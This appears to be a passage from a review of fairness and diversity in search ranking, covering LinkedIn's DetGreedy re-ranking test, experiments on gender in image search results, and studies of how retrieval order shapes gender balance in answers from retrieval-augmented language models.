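Most of these experiments used different collections, retrieval models and settings. *FairDiverse* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that runs 29 fairness and diversity methods in a common framework. One test re-ranks the top 50 web pages for each of 198 queries, each with three to eight subtopics, and scores the top ten results.

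| Method | Alpha-NDCG | Subtopic recall |
|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | 0.284 | 0.470 |
| PM-2 | 0.368 | 0.571 |
| DALETOR, trained for diversity | 0.373 | 0.564 |
| Prompts to GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.579 |
| Prompts to Claude 3.5 | 0.408 | 0.574 |
| DESA, trained for diversity | 0.445 | 0.591 |

PM-2 was clearly better than xQuAD in this test, whereas McDonald and colleagues found the reverse for fairness. The two results are compatible because this test measured coverage of subtopics, while McDonald and colleagues measured the exposure of author groups. Xu and colleagues used default settings and caution that they aimed to illustrate the toolkit, not to compare the methods.

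The toolkit's test of group fairness in search altered the data before training a ranking model, and used none of these diversification algorithms. The data covered 4,162 criminal defendants, 10% of whom were Black women. With unaltered data, Black women made up 10% of the top 100. One method, iFair, raised this to 42%, and NDCG fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Xu and colleagues treat a higher share as better, but the original ranking already matched the group's share of the data, so iFair made the ranking less proportional.

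## Evidence from hiring search, image search and generated answers

A fairer list helps people only if it changes what recruiters, viewers or readers do with it. In 2018 LinkedIn made its candidate rankings much more representative without a measurable loss of business, but its published results don't show whether women heard from more recruiters. Changing the gender balance of image results for a job slightly shifts viewers' estimates of the proportion of women in that job. When a language model writes an answer from retrieved documents, women's share of the answer can differ by ten percentage points from their share of exposure.

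### LinkedIn's test with recruiters

Geyik and colleagues, who proposed the prefix measure NDKL, also built a re-ranking method called DetGreedy for LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers use to search for candidates. DetGreedy aims for the gender mix of the qualified candidates. It fills the list from the top and applies two rules at each rank k:

1. If any group has fewer places than its target share × k, rounded down, choose the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are short.
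2. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that have fewer places than their target share × k, rounded up.

Suppose the target is 60% women and 40% men, and every man has a higher score than every woman:

| Rank | Minimum women so far | Minimum men so far | Chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man | Higher score |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Woman | Women are below the minimum |
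| 3 | 1 | 1 | Man | Higher score |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Woman | Women are below the minimum |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Woman | Women are below the minimum |

Women hold three of the five places, which matches the target, but they get only 49% of the exposure under the usual discount. If the pattern continued for 100 places, they would get about 58%. DetGreedy always meets the minimums with two or three groups if there are enough candidates, but it can fail with four or more.

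In a three-week test in 2018 involving hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, LinkedIn showed a random half results re-ranked by DetGreedy and the other half the ordinary ranking. A search counted as representative if neither gender fell below its rounded-down minimum at any rank. By this measure, 33% of searches were representative with the ordinary ranking and 95% with DetGreedy. DetGreedy enforces this rule directly, so the 95% is mainly evidence that the system worked as designed. One shortfall at one rank was enough to fail, so the two thirds of ordinary searches that failed were not necessarily badly skewed.

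MinSkew, the Skew for the more disadvantaged gender in each search, shows the size of the change better. Its average in the top 100 was −0.259 with the ordinary ranking (about 23% fewer places than the target) and −0.011 with DetGreedy (about 1% fewer).

The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by about 1% or less, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide.

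These are business measures rather than relevance judgments. A recruiter with a job to fill may send the same number of messages even if the candidates suit the job less well, and a candidate who replies positively may be interested but unqualified. Geyik and colleagues do not report hires. They also give only total messages, so it is unclear whether women received more of them or recruiters contacted the same mix of people as before.

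It is plausible that re-ranking did little harm, because the target followed the pool of qualified candidates, and large pools often contain many people with similar scores. As in the job-applicant example, re-ranking people with similar scores reduces relevance only slightly. But LinkedIn evaluated its own product, and the test is eight years old. It can't show how much harm a more demanding target would do, or how re-ranking would affect newer hiring tools.

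### How image results affect beliefs about jobs

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations with US employment figures. It estimated that for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, women would appear in about 45% of the images (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). It found weaker evidence that the results exaggerated existing imbalances. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) similarly found that men were overrepresented in the results for most of the jobs it examined. Women also appeared lower in the results than men for many jobs, so counting images would understate the gap in exposure.

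To test whether such results affect beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked people online what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, the same people saw eight images for an occupation, with a gender mix that the researchers had chosen, and answered the question again.

The new estimates moved slightly towards the share of women shown in the images. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share raised the estimate by 0.7 points (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 1.2). People's earlier opinions had a much larger effect, since an initial estimate 10 points higher led to a later one 8 points higher.

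Later work often reduces this result to a single figure. *Representativeness and face-ism*, for example, describes a shift of about 7% in perceptions, which is the effect of going from images of only men to images of only women. Correcting the average gap that Kay and colleagues found, by raising women's share from 45% to 50%, would move estimates by about a third of a percentage point.

The experiment measured beliefs immediately after one search. Kay and colleagues suggest, based on research into television, that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, but they did not test this. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) conclude that the growth of images online has made gender bias significantly worse. Their conclusion concerns online images in general, so it doesn't establish how much a search engine could change by re-ranking its results.

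Images may have more influence when people know little about a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans image results for four unfamiliar occupations: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. For each participant, they randomly assigned each occupation to a page with nine men for every woman or a page with equal numbers. These proportions resembled Google's results for the word "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality, respectively.

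According to the Institute for Public Relations, which summarizes this and two related studies with 137 and 128 participants, people who saw balanced results were more likely to think that women did the job and chose to hire more women. Hiring choices are closer to a real consequence than estimates of percentages, but these choices were hypothetical, and most employers know more about the jobs they fill than the participants knew about perukers (wig makers).

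### Searching again

Both experiments showed participants a fixed page of results, but a real searcher can change the query. Someone who sees only men for "plumber" may try "female plumber" and get a page full of women. That person has then seen both pages, but a fairness score for the original query covers only the first. People looking for the group that the first page left out also have to do the extra search.

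Measuring how often skewed results lead users to add a gender word to their search would require comparing users who see a skewed page with users who see a balanced page for the same query. Without random assignment, the comparison could be misleading, because people who already want pictures of women may word their first query differently.

The choice of queries limits the evidence too. *Perceptions in Pixels* points out that earlier studies of image search mostly used hand-picked queries, such as occupation names. Such studies can show that a query produces biased results, but not how often people see biased results in their own searches.

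### Balanced images can seem less relevant

In another experiment, Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose one of eight images for a business presentation and to rate how well the whole set matched the occupation. Participants preferred images that fit the occupation's usual gender. The odds that they chose a picture of a man were about 1.6 times as high for an occupation that was 75% male as for one that was 25% male. This estimate controls for how professional, competent or inappropriate the people in the pictures looked.

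Ratings of the whole set followed the same pattern. For an occupation in which 10% of workers are women, showing equal numbers of women and men instead of 10% women would roughly halve the odds of a higher rating, according to the study's fitted model. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, participants did not clearly prefer results dominated by either gender.

Unlike LinkedIn's result, this is a trade-off in users' judgments. The trade-off also depends on the target. Google's images were already fairly close to the actual workforce, so Kay and colleagues expected that matching it exactly would hardly affect ratings. Showing equal numbers of women and men would require much larger changes for many occupations.

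A search engine that learned relevance from such ratings or choices could treat a stereotyped page as the more relevant one. Asking users whether results are fair may not solve the problem. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognize biased results.

### From exposure to citations in generated answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The reader may never see the ranked documents, so a document's exposure matters mainly through its effect on the answer.

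Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, tested this with 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from the TREC 2022 data, half of women and half of men, covering 48 fields. For each question, the system found 50 candidates and gave the first 100 words of five biographies to the model gpt-4o-mini. The model then named influential people or role models in a field, and cited a biography for each. Tikoo compared four ranking methods in 80 trials each:

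- The standard ranker sorts biographies by how similar their text is to the question.
- The stochastic ranker draws the order at random but favours biographies with higher scores.
- Forced exposure tries to fill about half of the places with women.
- The representative stochastic ranker tracks women's exposure as it builds the list, and adjusts the chances of selection to bring that exposure to half.

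| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited biographies | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.50% | 13.44% | 86.50% |
| Stochastic | 9.41% | 11.01% | 77.92% |
| Forced exposure | 29.21% | 35.08% | 87.50% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.29% | 63.02% | 61.00% |

The representative ranker came close to its exposure target, but women made up 63% of the people cited. Tikoo suggests that the model uses some sources more than others. Part of the gap may instead arise because exposure depends on rank, while citations all count equally. If women fill ranks two, three and four of a list of five, they have 53% of the exposure but 60% of the biographies. If the model cited all five, 60% of the people cited would be women, even if it did not use any source more than another.

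The same effect may explain the result for forced exposure. Two women at ranks four and five have 40% of the places but only 28% of the exposure. Forced exposure also seems to have missed its quota in some trials, since the lowest share of exposure in the published results is zero.

The last column of the table, which Tikoo calls utility, measures whether the answer correctly cites the biographies the model received. It doesn't measure whether the people are influential in the field or whether readers would find the answer useful. The drop from 86.5% to 61% is a loss of citation accuracy. Tikoo attributes it to less relevant biographies moving up, but reports no NDCG or other relevance score to confirm this.

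The experiment supports the claim that changing retrieval can greatly change who appears in an answer. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the overshoot, because it used one small model and the cited shares were reported without a margin of error.

### Fair retrieval and the quality of answers

Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, studied fairness to individual documents rather than to demographic groups. They tested all 12 combinations of three retrieval methods and four language models on seven tasks in which the model adapts its answers to a user's earlier documents. For each question, they drew 100 rankings and gave the model the top five documents from each.

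They also replaced relevance judgments with a test of usefulness. A document counted as useful if the model scored higher on the task with it than with no document. This test suits generated answers better than human relevance judgments do, but it assesses documents one at a time and so misses any that help only in combination.

Kim and Diaz measured how concentrated exposure was on a scale from 0, for a random order, to 1, for a fixed list. At values between 0 and 0.2, answer quality fell by 0.03 to 0.20 for all 12 combinations on both tasks reported in detail. With less randomness, most changes were not statistically significant, and nearly all of the significant ones were improvements. On a task that generates text from news articles, one combination scored about 0.43 with fairly even exposure, up from 0.32 with a fixed list.

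Greater fairness therefore lowered scores little or not at all until the order became almost random, possibly because randomness removes distracting documents that the fixed list always includes. But the comparison did not match questions across levels of fairness, so easier questions may have raised some of the scores. On the news task, 31% of documents were useful, so a random choice does less harm there than in web search, where most documents are irrelevant.

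Kim and Diaz used a second language model to check whether each document supported an answer, in order to see which sources had affected it. More even exposure generally led to more even use of sources, but answers drew on fewer of the documents given to the answering model. When only a few documents were very useful, that model's reliance on them could make its use of sources less even than their exposure in retrieval.

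Fairness to individual documents does not ensure group fairness. Tikoo's stochastic ranker, which used Kim and Diaz's method, gave women 9% of the exposure, compared with 12.5% from the standard ranker. The difference was not significant, but randomness did not correct the imbalance. If the retrieval scores favour men, drawing documents according to those scores will favour men too.

### When balanced documents give unbalanced answers

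Language models can also have gender biases that don't come from the retrieved documents, and the first document doesn't necessarily influence their answers most. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 220 questions about occupations. Each question offered a woman and a man who both had the occupation, such as the philosophers Susanne Langer and Plato, so either answer was correct. The bias score was 1 if the model always chose the woman and −1 if it always chose the man, and a refusal counted as 0.

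They varied the gender of the documents at each rank and found that a simple formula often predicted the result:

bias of the answers = sum, over the ranks, of (weight of the rank × average gender score of the documents there) + the model's own leaning

Suppose a model receives one document with a weight of 0.6 and has a leaning of −0.2. If half the documents are about women, the bias of its answers is −0.2, so it chooses the man 60% of the time. To get an even split of answers, the system would have to retrieve documents about women two thirds of the time.

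The weights differed between models. Llama relied most on the first documents, as human searchers do, while Qwen relied more on later ones for these questions. With five documents, some ranks had negative weights, so a woman's biography there made the model slightly more likely to choose the man. An exposure score based on human attention could therefore rate a set of documents as balanced even if its effect on a particular model is unbalanced.

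Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, uses the formula to choose documents that are as relevant as possible while keeping the predicted bias within 0.1 of zero. The table gives the measured bias before and after they applied it.

| Model | No documents | Two documents, ordinary retrieval | Two documents, FARO | Five documents, ordinary retrieval | Five documents, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.073 | −0.800 | 0.018 | −0.664 | −0.132 |
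| Gemma | −0.032 | −0.486 | −0.086 | −0.418 | −0.250 |
| Mistral | 0 | −0.764 | 0.077 | −0.495 | −0.155 |
| Qwen | −0.255 | −0.755 | −0.018 | −0.482 | −0.091 |

Ordinary retrieval made the models choose men far more often, because the collection contained more biographies of men and the retrieval method favoured them further. Llama chose the man 54% of the time without documents and 90% with two. FARO removed most of this bias, but with five documents it missed the target for three of the four models. The miss was largest for Gemma, for which the formula's predictions were also least accurate.

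The documents FARO selected were somewhat less similar to the questions. On a scale where 1 is the most similar set of documents available and 0 the least, FARO scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on the gender questions. Similarity is only the retrieval system's estimate of relevance. Since both answers to every question were acceptable, the experiment couldn't measure whether FARO made answers less accurate.

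A bias score near zero can also be misleading when a model refuses to answer. Gemma's score without documents, −0.032, looks almost perfectly balanced, but the model refused 213 of the 220 questions. The score implies that Gemma chose the man in all seven questions it answered.
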